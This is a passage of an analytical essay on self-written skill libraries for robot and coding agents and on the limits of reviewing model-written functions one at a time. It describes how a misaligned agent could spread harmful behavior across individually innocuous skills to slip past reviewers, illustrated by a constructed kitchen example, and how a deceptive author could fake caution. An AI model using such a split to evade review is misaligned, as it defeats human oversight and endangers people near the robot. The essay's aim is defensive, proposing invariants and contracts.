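# Malicious behavior split across individually innocuous model-written functions

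## What is a library of model-written skills, and how do new skills get in?

A skill library is a saved collection of functions or small programs, called skills, that an AI agent wrote for earlier tasks and can reuse in later ones. The agent is typically a large language model (a program that has learned from text and can write code) inside software that runs the code it writes. The idea came to robotics from a video game in 2023, and by 2026 several research groups had agents building skill libraries for robot arms, with skills for tasks like gripping a wide bowl by its rim.

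Skills use primitives, the built-in functions that engineers supply, such as "close the gripper" or "read a file". For each new job, the agent writes a task program that calls stored skills.

Someone who has to keep such a library safe will probably start with per-function review, which means judging each skill from its own code and description, without looking at its callers or the other skills. This works well when a dangerous skill looks dangerous by itself, but it can miss a harmful combination, which is a set of skills that are each acceptable alone but cause harm when used together. In an invented example, one skill moves a robot arm to a saved position by the shortest path that avoids everything on a list of obstacles, and another empties the list at the end of a job so that the next job starts clean. A reviewer could reasonably approve both. But if a task program runs the cleanup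 and then the move, the arm no longer avoids the obstacles and can hit objects on the table.

Individually harmless skills can combine to cause harm without anyone intending it. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its operators did not intend and would not approve, could in principle arrange this deliberately, because it writes both the skills and the task programs that call them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, mentions one attack on robots that built harmful sequences out of individually benign actions, which language-level filters missed.

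### One turn of the cycle

The game-playing agent in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a simple example of the whole cycle. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, by writing JavaScript.

The system first proposes a task that looks achievable, such as making a stone shovel. GPT-4 gets a prompt with the primitives, the most relevant skills already in the library, the state of the game and some guidelines, one of which reads "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." It writes a function and the system runs it. The game returns messages (for instance, that the player needs seven more iron ingots), and the code interpreter returns any errors. A new skill must then pass an acceptance test before the system stores it. In Voyager, a second instance of GPT-4 acts as the critic. It receives the task and the state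 of the game, decides whether the player has done the task, and offers advice if not. GPT-4 then revises the function and tries again. After four rounds without success, the system moves on to another task.

Once the critic approves, the function goes into the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of it, and the system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The library stores the code with this embedding as its key. For a later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough suggestion for solving it, and the system searches the library with that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. The five closest skills go into GPT-4's prompt, and the new function can call them. That function can then enter the library too, so over time skills come to depend on several layers of earlier skills.

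As Wang and colleagues describe it, the critic receives the task and the state of the game, but not the function's code. Acceptance therefore shows only that the code produced the desired result once. The search for stored skills uses their descriptions, so a few model-written sentences largely determine when a piece of code is used again.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of the literature on agent skills, formally defines a skill as a tuple $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. Here $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is its policy, $T$ is the condition under which it stops, and $R$ is its interface (name, parameters and return values). The policy maps the agent's observations and history to an element of $A \cup \Sigma$, where $A$ is the set of primitive actions and $\Sigma$ is the skill library. Any step of a skill may therefore be a call to another skill,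 so what $\pi$ does depends on what $\Sigma$ contains when it runs.

### From robot programs to robot libraries

Language models began writing robot code slightly before Voyager. In early 2022, a language model usually picked robot skills one at a time from a fixed list. Later that year, Code as Policies had the model write Python instead. After seeing a few examples, the model wrote programs that queried the robot's perception functions, did geometric arithmetic and called control primitives, using loops where needed. Li and colleagues report that these programs succeeded 80% of the time on long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, compared with 64% for a planner working in natural language. Libraries became possible because, as they also point out, an agent can keep a program after the episode that produced it, then run it again or edit it.

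Lifelong Robot Library Learning, or LRLL, extended skill libraries to robot code in 2024. According to the survey, LRLL stores each experience as an instruction, the code that carried it out, and code that tests for success. It accepts an experience only if the test passes on the simulator's state. Periodically, the system looks for code that recurs across its stored experiences, turns it into new functions, and rewrites the stored programs to call them. It then replays old tasks with only the rewritten programs in memory. If a task that used to work now fails, the system translates the earlier successful program to use the new functions and puts it back into memory. The success rate on tasks that combine new and earlier material was 88.1% with the rewriting step and 80.6% without it.

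This makes review awkward, though, because code that someone may have read in one piece is now spread across several functions for tidiness and reuse, not safety. Benign libraries split behavior across functions all the time, so a split is no evidence of bad intent.

The systems of 2026 have more elaborate admission procedures. *Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three language-model agents. A Proposer writes programs and suggests skills, using only information that a real robot would also have. A Verifier diagnoses the results using hidden simulator data. A Governor decides what enters the library, after 25 validation runs from starting conditions not used in training. The library contains local skills, such as grasping an object, and task-level skills that combine local skills with planning and recovery. The library is frozen after training in simulation.

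On a real robot arm, mean task completion rose from 27.5% with no skills to 78.75% with both local and task-level skills. One task was to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it again. The robot never managed this with either kind of skill alone, but with both it succeeded in half of its 20 trials. Skills are meant to do together what they can't do separately, and a reviewer worried about harmful combinations is worried about this same property.

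*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, describes a skill library that stores repairs. In one episode, a household robot kept finding a radio on a table but failing to drive up to it, because each target position fell inside the safety margin that the planner keeps around the table. The agent read the log, identified the cause, and wrote a routine that tries other angles of approach. The resulting library entry describes the failure, the repair, and when to apply it, with a code sketch if that helps. Before an entry is added, a fresh agent receives it and attempts the original task independently. A coordinator promotes only reusable entries whose success that agent reproduced, and also checks that the entry complies with the policy on which functions an agent may use.

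The word "skill" covers different kinds of objects. Voyager and LRLL store code, Skill2Real stores a code template with written guidance and a short description of the state, and ASPIRE stores mainly text. Text guidance creates an extra problem for per-function review because the code that will move the robot does not exist yet. A later agent will write that code for a different task, with the guidance in its prompt.

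### What the acceptance tests measure

Li and colleagues sort the acceptance tests in this literature into six mechanisms:

- Storing on success: the system keeps code from runs that succeeded. CaP-X, a benchmark and agent for robot programming, does this.
- A model judge: a language or vision model looks at the outcome and decides, like Voyager's critic.
- Privileged state: a check reads the simulator's internal state, which can include facts that a real robot could not observe. LRLL and Skill2Real's Verifier work this way.
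- A human: in LYRA, which builds its library from people's corrections, a person accepts each skill.
- A held-out comparison: the candidate competes with the current version from starting conditions that nobody used to develop it. Skill2Real's Governor is an example.
- A multi-criteria check: a system named Teach and Grow tries each skill in new scenes and also examines its scope, its compatibility with the software that will run it, its own test of the outcome, its recovery behavior and its origin.

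Most of these checks test whether the task succeeded, and a held-out comparison does so over more runs. A human reviewer can consider other things, and the multi-criteria check also looks beyond the outcome. Skill2Real's Governor evaluates the whole updated library, so a new skill runs alongside the old ones. But it judges the library on task completion, failure and regression against the earlier version, so it would detect a combination of skills that breaks tasks but probably miss one that finishes the task and does damage on the way.

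VASO is the one clear exception in the survey. It translates the plans that result from a skill into a formal model and checks that model against written safety rules. Its guarantee applies to the model and holds only if the mapping from robot states to the symbols in the rules is correct.

Reading the code plays a small part in how new skills are admitted. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes something close to a per-function review. A language model receives one piece of robot code, the list of primitives and the goal of the task, and flags problems such as random trial and error, redundant operations or missing error handling. None of the five problems on its list concerns harm, and its findings don't block any code. The prompt also doesn't include the rest of the library.

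Code can pass a success test and still contain faults. *RoboDx* (2026) measures how often this happens with bugs that look accidental rather than malicious. Its generator plants faults in working robot navigation software, a coding agent attempts a repair, and hidden checks, including 21 simulated missions, grade the result. On the tasks with two faults, an agent produced 49 repairs that passed every hidden check, but only 17 of them had removed both faults. This is partly because of what *RoboDx* calls a quiet fault, which makes no mission fail unless the other fault is also present. Once the other fault is fixed, the quiet one no longer shows up in the tests, although the code is still wrong. These faults are in lines of code, not stored skills, but they have the structure of a harmful combination, and the tests did not detect the part that remained.

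Even a perfect judge of task success would miss much physical harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scores to existing simulated benchmarks for learned robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its safety rules were invariants, conditions on the state of the system that must hold at all times. For example, contact forces must stay under 200 newtons, an uninvolved object may move at most 5 millimetres, and a held object may tilt at most 15 degrees in transit. A rule applied only where the task allowed it, so a robot that had to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack was not penalized for tilting it. The fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. On a kitchen benchmark, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule.

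A 6-millimetre nudge counts as a violation in these results, and Fan and colleagues describe their thresholds as stand-ins for use in simulators, not as certified limits. The policies also contain no skills for anyone to review. The gap between the two measurements is still relevant, though, and there is some evidence of the same gap in agents that write code. The survey summarizes SafeHarness, a 2026 study in which coding agents had skills but no protective software around them. The experimenters told the agents to avoid obstacles, but the agents displaced them in most episodes. One agent's traces show that it discussed the obstacles explicitly in its reasoning and then ignored them in its plans.

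### What happens after admission

Skills tend to stay in a library once they are admitted. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation of ASPIRE that its verifying agent tests each entry only at admission, and nobody tests it again as the library grows. According to Li and colleagues, neither Voyager nor ASPIRE has a step for removing entries, though a few other systems do revise and delete them. Li and colleagues also cite an ASPIRE result in which a larger library did worse than a smaller one, although every entry in both had passed the same admission process. Under changed task conditions, the robot turned on a stove and put a coffee pot on it in 68% of trials with a library learned from 50 earlier tasks, but in 26% with a library learned from 90.

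Skills can also grow large. In a report on 123 rounds of automated skill discovery, which the survey also covers, one perception skill reached 3,056 lines and 33 separate thresholds, while the target task failed in all 486 attempts. Per-function review of that skill would take substantial work.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven language models that improve robot programs from their own experience, shows what persistence can do. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had to practise without an outside judge, so it wrote its own function to detect whether an object had reached its place. It calibrated the function on sixteen episodes, including three failures in which the object happened not to have moved. The function later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because its result also determined when the robot stopped, 637 attempts ended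 without another try at grasping. The agent saved the result in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without that function scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

That mistake was accidental and happened in a simulator, but it should still interest a reviewer. A plausible function was tested only narrowly, and the damage appeared in other code that relied on its answer. Reuse can spread such an error to many programs. In the same study, 66 later programs imported a single skill for pinching the rim of a bowl, although that skill was a good one.

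Wang and colleagues also swapped libraries between models. On RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library and 42.4% with the library it had written itself. It scored 60.6% with the library Opus had written and 55.7% with one from the open-weight model Kimi-k3. Single runs in this study vary a lot, but each borrowed-library score comes from three runs over all the tasks. I would not draw conclusions from the small drop from 46.9% to 42.4%, but the 18-point difference between GPT-5.6-sol's own library and Opus's is hard to explain by chance.

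An operator who runs GPT-5.6-sol on such tasks therefore has a good reason to replace its library with another model's. He and colleagues already did something similar on hardware when they tested Skill2Real on the physical arm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the task programs, and the skills came from training runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. A skill may thus be called by a model that did not write it and has only the stored entry to rely on, so a well-behaved agent could call a skill written by a misaligned one.

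### Skills an agent writes and skills a user installs

"Skill" also has a second, more commercial meaning. Several coding agents accept skill packages in a shared format, a folder with a file named SKILL.md that holds a description and instructions, often with scripts alongside. Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoSkill* that agents load the description at startup and the instructions on demand, but only run the scripts, so the model need never read the code. People wrote most of these packages by hand, and users can install them from public registries. The obvious danger is that a stranger will publish a malicious package. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

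The folder format doesn't show whether a skill came with the system or was written by an agent. In EvoSkill, an agent writes its own skill folders and keeps a new version if it scores well enough on held-out questions. One experiment used only 17 such questions. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a robot system that comes with general skills in the same format, while the agent adds its own code.

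A self-written skill library differs from a package registry in who writes the entries. Packages in a registry come from many people who mostly don't know each other, and a risky pair is usually first combined on a user's machine. In a self-written library, one agent may have written every skill. It could see existing skills when it wrote each new one, and it may well write the task program that later combines them. Judging entries as if they were independent is a fair approximation for a registry, but for a self-written library it assumes that the agent didn't plan a harmful combination.

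## What can a reviewer not learn from reading one function?

Suppose a kitchen robot has these three skills in its library. The example is constructed and doesn't come from a real system.

```python
def put_away_towel(towel):
    place(towel, load("dropoff"))

def reset_dropoff():
    save("dropoff", nearest_surface(flat=True, clear=True, cooler_than=100))

def preheat(burner, level):
    turn_on(burner, level)
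```

The first skill puts a towel at a saved drop-off spot, which is initially a shelf. The second saves a new spot, the nearest flat surface that is clear and not hot, which could be a cold hob. The third turns on a burner when a task requires it.

Each skill is harmless alone, and so is each pair. With the first two, a towel may end up on a cold hob. With the first and third, the burner gets hot, but the towel goes to the shelf. With the second and third, the saved drop-off spot may be a hot burner, but no skill puts a towel there. With all three, the robot can choose the hob as its drop-off spot, heat it, and leave a towel on it.

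Even then, the order matters. If each skill runs once and the burner heats up quickly, the towel ends up on a hot burner in only two of the six possible orders, the ones where `reset_dropoff` runs first. If the burner is already hot when it runs, `reset_dropoff` picks another surface, and if the towel is already on the shelf, it stays there. A test that used one of the other four orders would pass.

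The calls don't have to be in the same task program either. The drop-off spot stays saved between tasks, so the robot could change it to the hob while tidying up on Monday and burn a towel while making dinner on Tuesday. Tuesday's program would contain only `preheat` and `put_away_towel`, which are harmless together if the drop-off spot is still the shelf.

Even a careful reviewer who asked for more checks could miss the problem. `put_away_towel` could check that the surface isn't hot, but that wouldn't help if the burner came on afterwards. `preheat` could check that nothing is on the burner, but there is usually supposed to be a pan there. The check would have to distinguish a pan from a towel, and a reviewer who read only that function's one line of code would have no reason to think of towels.

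The code also doesn't show whether the agent meant to cause harm. An agent that once failed to find a free surface could have written `reset_dropoff` in good faith, and a misaligned agent could have written the same line to burn the towel.

### What lies outside the text

A reviewer reading one function can't see what values its callers pass. `preheat` is dangerous only for the burner with the towel on it, and the caller picks the burner. The reviewer also can't see how callers use the value the function returns. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git. One of its functions reads incoming data and, if it gets an empty packet, reports success and returns a null pointer, which points to nothing. That could be a sensible way to signal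 that there was no content, but a caller used the pointer without checking it, so the program could crash.

One function also shows little about shared state. `put_away_towel` reads the saved drop-off spot, but its code doesn't show which other skills can change that spot. A robot's skills also share the physical scene, and a towel's position may not appear in any variable.

A reviewer reading one function also can't see which units and types other code uses. The limit of 100 in `reset_dropoff` is lukewarm in Fahrenheit but the boiling point of water in Celsius. The unit depends on the function that reads the temperature sensor.

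The order of calls caused a real flaw in a Linux driver for sharing USB devices over a network, an example from *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A short function in the driver releases a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The function looks correct, but if devices are connected and disconnected in certain orders, the driver calls it for a lock that doesn't exist, and the operating system crashes.

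Finally, a reviewer has to know which other functions are available and which of them a call will reach. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) describe a bug that their analysis tool, Pulse-X, reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A function called a helper, `app_malloc`, to get memory and then used the result, although the helper could return a null pointer. An OpenSSL maintainer replied that this was a false alarm, because `app_malloc` stops the program when it can't get memory. But two functions in different files were named `app_malloc`, and the maintainer was thinking of the one that the code didn't call. If a program's maintainer can make this mistake, so can a reviewer of a skill library, especially where an agent may replace a skill and keep its name.

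### How often the missing information matters

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often a reader needs such information to recognize a security flaw in ordinary software. They first surveyed 81 papers on using machine learning to find vulnerabilities, which leading software engineering and security venues published from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 88% defined the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw, which is close to per-function review.

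To see whether the question can be answered at all, Risse and colleagues randomly drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. The 300 functions came from 80 open-source projects, and most of the code in these datasets is in C. Two security researchers independently judged every function, using the patch that fixed it and the public vulnerability report where one existed. They first decided whether the function really was the source of a vulnerability, and agreed on 82% of the functions. For the real vulnerabilities, they then decided whether a reader could identify the flaw from the function alone, and agreed on 98%. They settled disagreements by discussion. The labelling took more than 150 hours.

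Only 151 of the 300 functions were vulnerable, so about half of the labels were wrong or undecidable. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function. In 73 cases they needed to know how another function behaves, and in 64 they needed to know what arguments callers pass. The other 14 depended on global variables and settings, type declarations, or the environment in which the program runs. The kitchen example involved much the same kinds of information, although shared state is less prominent here than it would probably be for a robot.

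In the reverse experiment, the researchers took 30 functions labeled "secure" from each dataset and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each function would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. In 233 of the 241 cases across both experiments, the function's code alone was not enough to tell whether it was vulnerable. The paper summarizes this as "more than 90%".

Two choices in the study probably push this number up. When a developer could fix a flaw in either a function or its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a flaw depends on the caller almost by definition. The requirement to invent a program in which a function goes wrong is also fairly easy to meet, because a great many C functions crash if they receive a null pointer. The share is lower, but still a majority, in a later sample from *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li,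 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a language-model judge classified 99 of 138 vulnerable functions as needing outside evidence.

If a function's code rarely contains the answer, it is odd that published detectors scored so well. Risse and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a function, with no information about the structure of the code. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

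| Dataset | Best published system (F1) | Word counts only (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On two of the datasets, then, someone can get a high score without understanding what the code does. This doesn't prove that the published systems work that way, and the same method largely fails on DiverseVul. But anyone choosing an automated reviewer for a skill library should be wary of a good score on isolated functions, because part of it may reflect vocabulary, which the skill's writer chooses.

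More recent language models have a related problem. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) used a stricter test, in which a model sees a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after developers fixed it. The model gets credit only if it flags the first version and clears the second.

Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability $p$. It flags both versions of a pair with probability $p^2$ and clears both with probability $(1-p)^2$. It gets the pair right with probability $p(1-p)$ and backwards with the same probability, so subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones gives zero on average, whatever $p$ is.

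Seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, correctly labeled both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the code in 6% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. On a set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 labeled 17.7% correctly and 1.9% backwards. It labeled both versions vulnerable in 53.3% of pairs and both safe in 27.1%. GPT-5.2 labeled both vulnerable in 81.9%. So these models do detect some fixes, but most of their labels depend on code that the two versions share.

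Cichoń and Dmitruk also found evidence that the text of a function carries more information than the verdicts suggest. For six smaller open models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the code. This classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in about 81% of pairs. However, its signal tracks code that a fix adds, such as a new check. A reviewer of a new skill has no fixed version to compare against, and would have to notice that a check is missing without knowing whether another function already performs it.

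### Manifest and latent bugs

Le and colleagues distinguish manifest bugs from latent ones. A manifest bug occurs whatever the callers do, so a reader can establish it from the function and the known behavior of whatever it calls. A latent bug occurs only if the callers do something in particular.

Risse and colleagues give an example of a latent bug in a function that divides an array into a given number of equal pieces. The function first checks that the array will divide evenly. If a caller asks for zero pieces, this check divides by zero and the program crashes. This is a real vulnerability, CVE-2021-29599. But someone who reads only the function can't tell whether anyone ever asks for zero pieces, because every caller might rule that out beforehand. If the function itself set the number of pieces to zero, the bug would be manifest.

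Pulse-X makes the distinction automatically. It describes what a function $f$ can do with statements of the form

$$[\text{presumption}]\; f\; [\epsilon : \text{result}]$$

Such a statement means that every final state matching the result can arise from running $f$ in some starting state that matches the presumption. The symbol $\epsilon$ is either *ok*, for a normal ending, or *er*, for an error. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny function, `deref(x)`, which writes the number 10 to the memory address $x$. Pulse-X derives

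$$[x = \text{NULL}]\; \texttt{deref}(x)\; [er : x = \text{NULL}]$$

A function that fails only when it receives a null pointer has a latent bug, because the failure depends on what the caller passes. A manifest bug does not depend on the caller, and *Outcome Logic* (2023) expresses this by requiring that the program can reach the error from any starting state.

With a few exceptions, such as memory leaks, Pulse-X reports only manifest bugs to developers. Otherwise it would flag every function like `deref`, which is safe unless a caller passes it a null pointer. Pulse-X still stores these latent findings. If another function does pass `deref` a null pointer, Pulse-X combines that call with the stored finding and reports a manifest bug in the caller.

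This is a sensible policy for a program whose callers already exist, because many latent bugs never cause trouble. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), an agent tried to trigger known bugs through the public entry points of running applications and could not reach 94 of the 137 bugs that an earlier audit had labelled latent.

When a skill is reviewed for admission to a library, most of the code that will call it doesn't exist yet. If the reviewer discards latent findings then, the ones needed to detect harmful combinations are lost too. `put_away_towel` has a latent fault because the saved spot may be hot, and `preheat` has one because something flammable may be on the burner. Someone has to store those findings and check them again when a new task program calls the skills. Even that isn't enough for the Tuesday dinner, because Tuesday's program is harmful only if an earlier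 program moved the drop-off spot.

### Showing the reviewer more code

Giving the reviewer the related functions as well sometimes solves this problem. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux driver that gets a piece of text from a helper function and uses the result without checking it. The helper calls another function, which may return a null pointer when memory runs out. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, consistently classified the driver code as safe when given only that code. When also given the helper's code, it identified the missing check.

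The benefit of seeing more code is much harder to find across whole datasets. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* tested two older code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on three datasets where half of the functions were vulnerable. When the models were given a function's callers, the functions it calls, and the global variables it uses, as well as the function itself, their accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by between 0.5 and 3.2 percentage points. This shows that extra code can make a reviewer less accurate, but it is weak evidence about current language models with room for a whole library, because the models tested can read only short inputs.

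The same researchers then built CPRVul, a system in which a language model first writes a short security summary of each related function and ranks the summaries by relevance. A second model, trained on written examples of reasoning about vulnerabilities, takes the target function with the most relevant summaries and classifies it as vulnerable or not. On PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, CPRVul reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder using the function alone.

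Most of the improvement came from training the model to reason. Removing that training cut accuracy on PrimeVul to 52.5%, barely better than chance, while removing the summaries and ranking cut it only to 65.4%. So the related code was useful mainly to a model that had been trained to reason about it.

CPRVul did best on flaws in access control, where the check that protects a function is often in a different function. Accuracy on those rose from 52% to 79% on PrimeVul. It had more trouble with double-free errors, in which a program releases the same memory twice. On TitanVul, another of the datasets, accuracy on these errors fell from 69% to 62%, though the sample was just 29 functions. A double free depends on what happened earlier along a particular path through the program. The burned towel in the kitchen example depends on earlier steps in the same way, so it may also be in the harder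 group.

Lira and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four larger language models and also found no consistent gain from adding callers or called functions. GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 74% to 54% on the same 237 functions when it was also given the functions they called, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 98%. But every function in this test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. This is a serious weakness in the test because the models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study often flagged both versions of a function.

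Haiku wasn't just answering by reflex, though. Lira and colleagues hand-checked a sample of its explanations from the condition in which it saw only the function, and it had correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of cases. This is compatible with the finding that nobody can recognize these flaws without context, because the two studies tested different things. An experienced reader of `deref` can easily say that a null pointer would crash it, but they need to see the callers to know whether any of them will pass it one.

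### Findings with conditions attached

A reviewer can therefore write down what would have to go wrong, instead of answering yes or no. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) presents CREED, a tool that does this. CREED is partly a response to the results of *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, which Liu and Böhme also worked on.

CREED gives a language model a single function and instructions to analyze it in steps. The model identifies what the code does, line by line and as a whole. For each action, it infers what the developer must have believed, such as that a pointer is valid or that a user has permission. It then judges whether that belief is reasonable by ordinary security standards and works out the conditions under which it would be false. Each finding includes those conditions.

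One of the test cases is a sign-in function that does a slow calculation on the password only if the user exists. An attacker can therefore find out who has an account by measuring the response time. The function returns the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, which is the standard way to hide this information, and the developer apparently believed it was enough. CREED found the flaw, and the four other tools in the comparison did not.

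Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in ten programming languages. Forty were errors in application logic, such as a missing permission check, rather than memory-handling errors. This makes the set more like a skill library than the C code in the older datasets. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, CREED explained the root cause of 39 of the 50. It produced 310 findings in total, about eight for every known flaw it explained.

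Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of 50 functions by hand, and 37 were real vulnerabilities, including 14 that they hadn't been looking for. Of the 13 false alarms, ten described the conditions for a vulnerability correctly, but a caller or a protective function elsewhere prevented those conditions from occurring. Such false alarms are still useful from a reviewer who sees only one function, because they identify exactly what to check in the rest of the code.

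For `put_away_towel`, a finding of this kind might read: "assumes that the drop-off spot is cool and stays cool; fails if another skill moves the spot to a heat source, or if something heats it later." The reviewer can then search the library for skills that change the spot or turn on burners. If someone writes the assumption precisely enough for a program to check, it becomes part of a contract, which states what a function requires before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A rule against towels on hot burners would be an invariant instead.

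The workload could be a problem, because about six findings per function adds up in a large library. Liu and Böhme tried having three other language-model agents debate CREED's findings and discard weak ones. This cut the number of findings per explained flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but the system then explained only 18 of the 50 flaws instead of 39.

Some of the knowledge a reviewer needs isn't in any code. CREED missed a flaw in a file-sharing program because recognizing it required knowing the application's rule that a user who isn't allowed to download a file isn't allowed to share it either. More code wouldn't have helped, and someone would have had to supply the rule. Households and laboratories also have rules like this, and the robot's library won't necessarily contain them.

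### From accidents to deliberate harm

As far as anyone knows, developers introduced the vulnerabilities in these studies by accident, and other people found and fixed them. Some of the results apply better than others to a misaligned agent that hides harm on purpose.

The basic limit on per-function review applies equally to malicious code, because it doesn't depend on why anyone wrote the code. Call the function's text $f$ and everything else $c$, including the other skills, the saved state and the callers. Suppose that $f$ is harmless in situation $c_1$ and harmful in situation $c_2$. A reviewer who sees only $f$ has the same information in both situations, so any single yes-or-no verdict will be wrong in one of them. This is true of a person and of any language model, however capable. The reviewer could reject every function that is harmful in some situation, but by the standard that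 Risse and colleagues used, that would have meant rejecting 82 of 90 functions labeled "secure".

The percentages carry over much less well because they describe flaws in published software, many of them memory errors in C that have no direct equivalent in a robot skill written in Python. They also don't measure how often a misaligned agent would spread harmful behavior over several functions. The agent might put all of that behavior in one function, where a reviewer could catch it by reading that function.

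The accidental case understates the difficulty in one respect. When Risse and colleagues invented programs that made secure functions dangerous, the danger was hypothetical, because nobody was trying to create those programs in practice. A misaligned agent could write them itself. It would have less freedom than the researchers, who could invent any program, because its task programs normally have to do a job that someone asked for, and a reviewer can read those programs too.

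CREED's method also relies on the author's honesty, because it treats the code as evidence of what the author believed. For example, a check for a null pointer suggests that the author thought the pointer might be null, but a deceptive author could add the check just to appear careful. The later step, in which the model works out when an assumption would fail, is less vulnerable to this deception, because the conditions under which a towel catches fire don't depend on whether the author believed that the drop-off spot would stay cool.

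Even after finding the combination, a reviewer doesn't know whether it was deliberate. Either way, the immediate repair for the kitchen is to exclude the hob from the possible drop-off spots. But if the agent planned the fire, the reviewer also has reason to distrust everything else it wrote. To learn whether it did, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the three functions, such as a record of what the agent was doing when it wrote `reset_dropoff`.

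## When do safe functions guarantee a safe combination?

Reviewing functions one at a time can guarantee a safe combination if the reviewer tests every function against the same rule about the whole system. For example, a reviewer who checks whether `preheat` can ever break the rule "no flammable object on a burner that is on" will reject the function, but would have approved it after checking only that its behavior matches its name.

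### An invariant that every skill preserves

That rule is an invariant, so it has to hold at all times. $I$ is the set of states that satisfy it. A skill preserves the invariant if, whenever it starts in a state in $I$, the state is still in $I$ after each primitive call and when the skill ends.

Suppose that every skill in the library preserves the invariant and that the kitchen starts in $I$. Then no sequence of skills can take it out of $I$. The proof is by induction on the number of skills that have run:

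- Before any skill runs, the kitchen is in $I$ by assumption.
- If the kitchen is in $I$ after $n$ skills, the next skill starts in $I$. That skill preserves the invariant from every state in $I$, so the kitchen stays in $I$ while it runs and is still there after $n+1$ skills.

The guarantee holds for any choice of skills, in any order, with any arguments, even if a misaligned agent wrote the skills and picks the worst sequence it can find. A task program that also calls primitives directly needs the same check as a skill. The condition on each primitive call matters because a skill could put a towel on a lit burner and then take it off again. Comparing only the states before and after the skill would miss this.

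In the kitchen example, `preheat` fails review on its own. A towel on a cold burner satisfies the invariant, and `preheat` can turn that burner on without checking what is there. `put_away_towel` also fails, because the saved drop-off spot may be a lit burner. These two failures reveal the danger. `reset_dropoff` can make a burner the drop-off spot, but it passes because it neither moves objects nor turns anything on.

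A stricter invariant puts the fault there instead:

| Skill | No flammable object on a burner that is on | No flammable object on any burner, and the drop-off spot is not a burner |
|---|---|---|
| `put_away_towel` | Can break it | Preserves it |
| `reset_dropoff` | Preserves it | Can break it |
| `preheat` | Can break it | Preserves it |

Under the stricter rule, the only repair needed is to prevent `reset_dropoff` from ever selecting a burner. However, the rule also forbids some harmless states, such as a cookbook lying on a cold hob.

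An invariant avoids part of the problem with per-function review by limiting the surrounding code that a reviewer has to consider. Risse and colleagues had no such limit when they invented programs that made "secure" functions dangerous. `put_away_towel` is dangerous if the drop-off spot is a burner, but the reviewer can approve it because every other skill has to keep the spot off the burners.

### Contracts

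An invariant makes the same demand of every function, while a contract can make different demands of each. The usual notation is $\{P\}\,f\,\{Q\}$, which means that if $P$ holds when $f$ starts, $Q$ holds when it ends. Contracts chain together when one function guarantees what the next one requires:

$$\{P\}\,f\,\{Q\} \;\text{ and }\; \{Q\}\,g\,\{R\} \;\Rightarrow\; \{P\}\,f;g\,\{R\}$$

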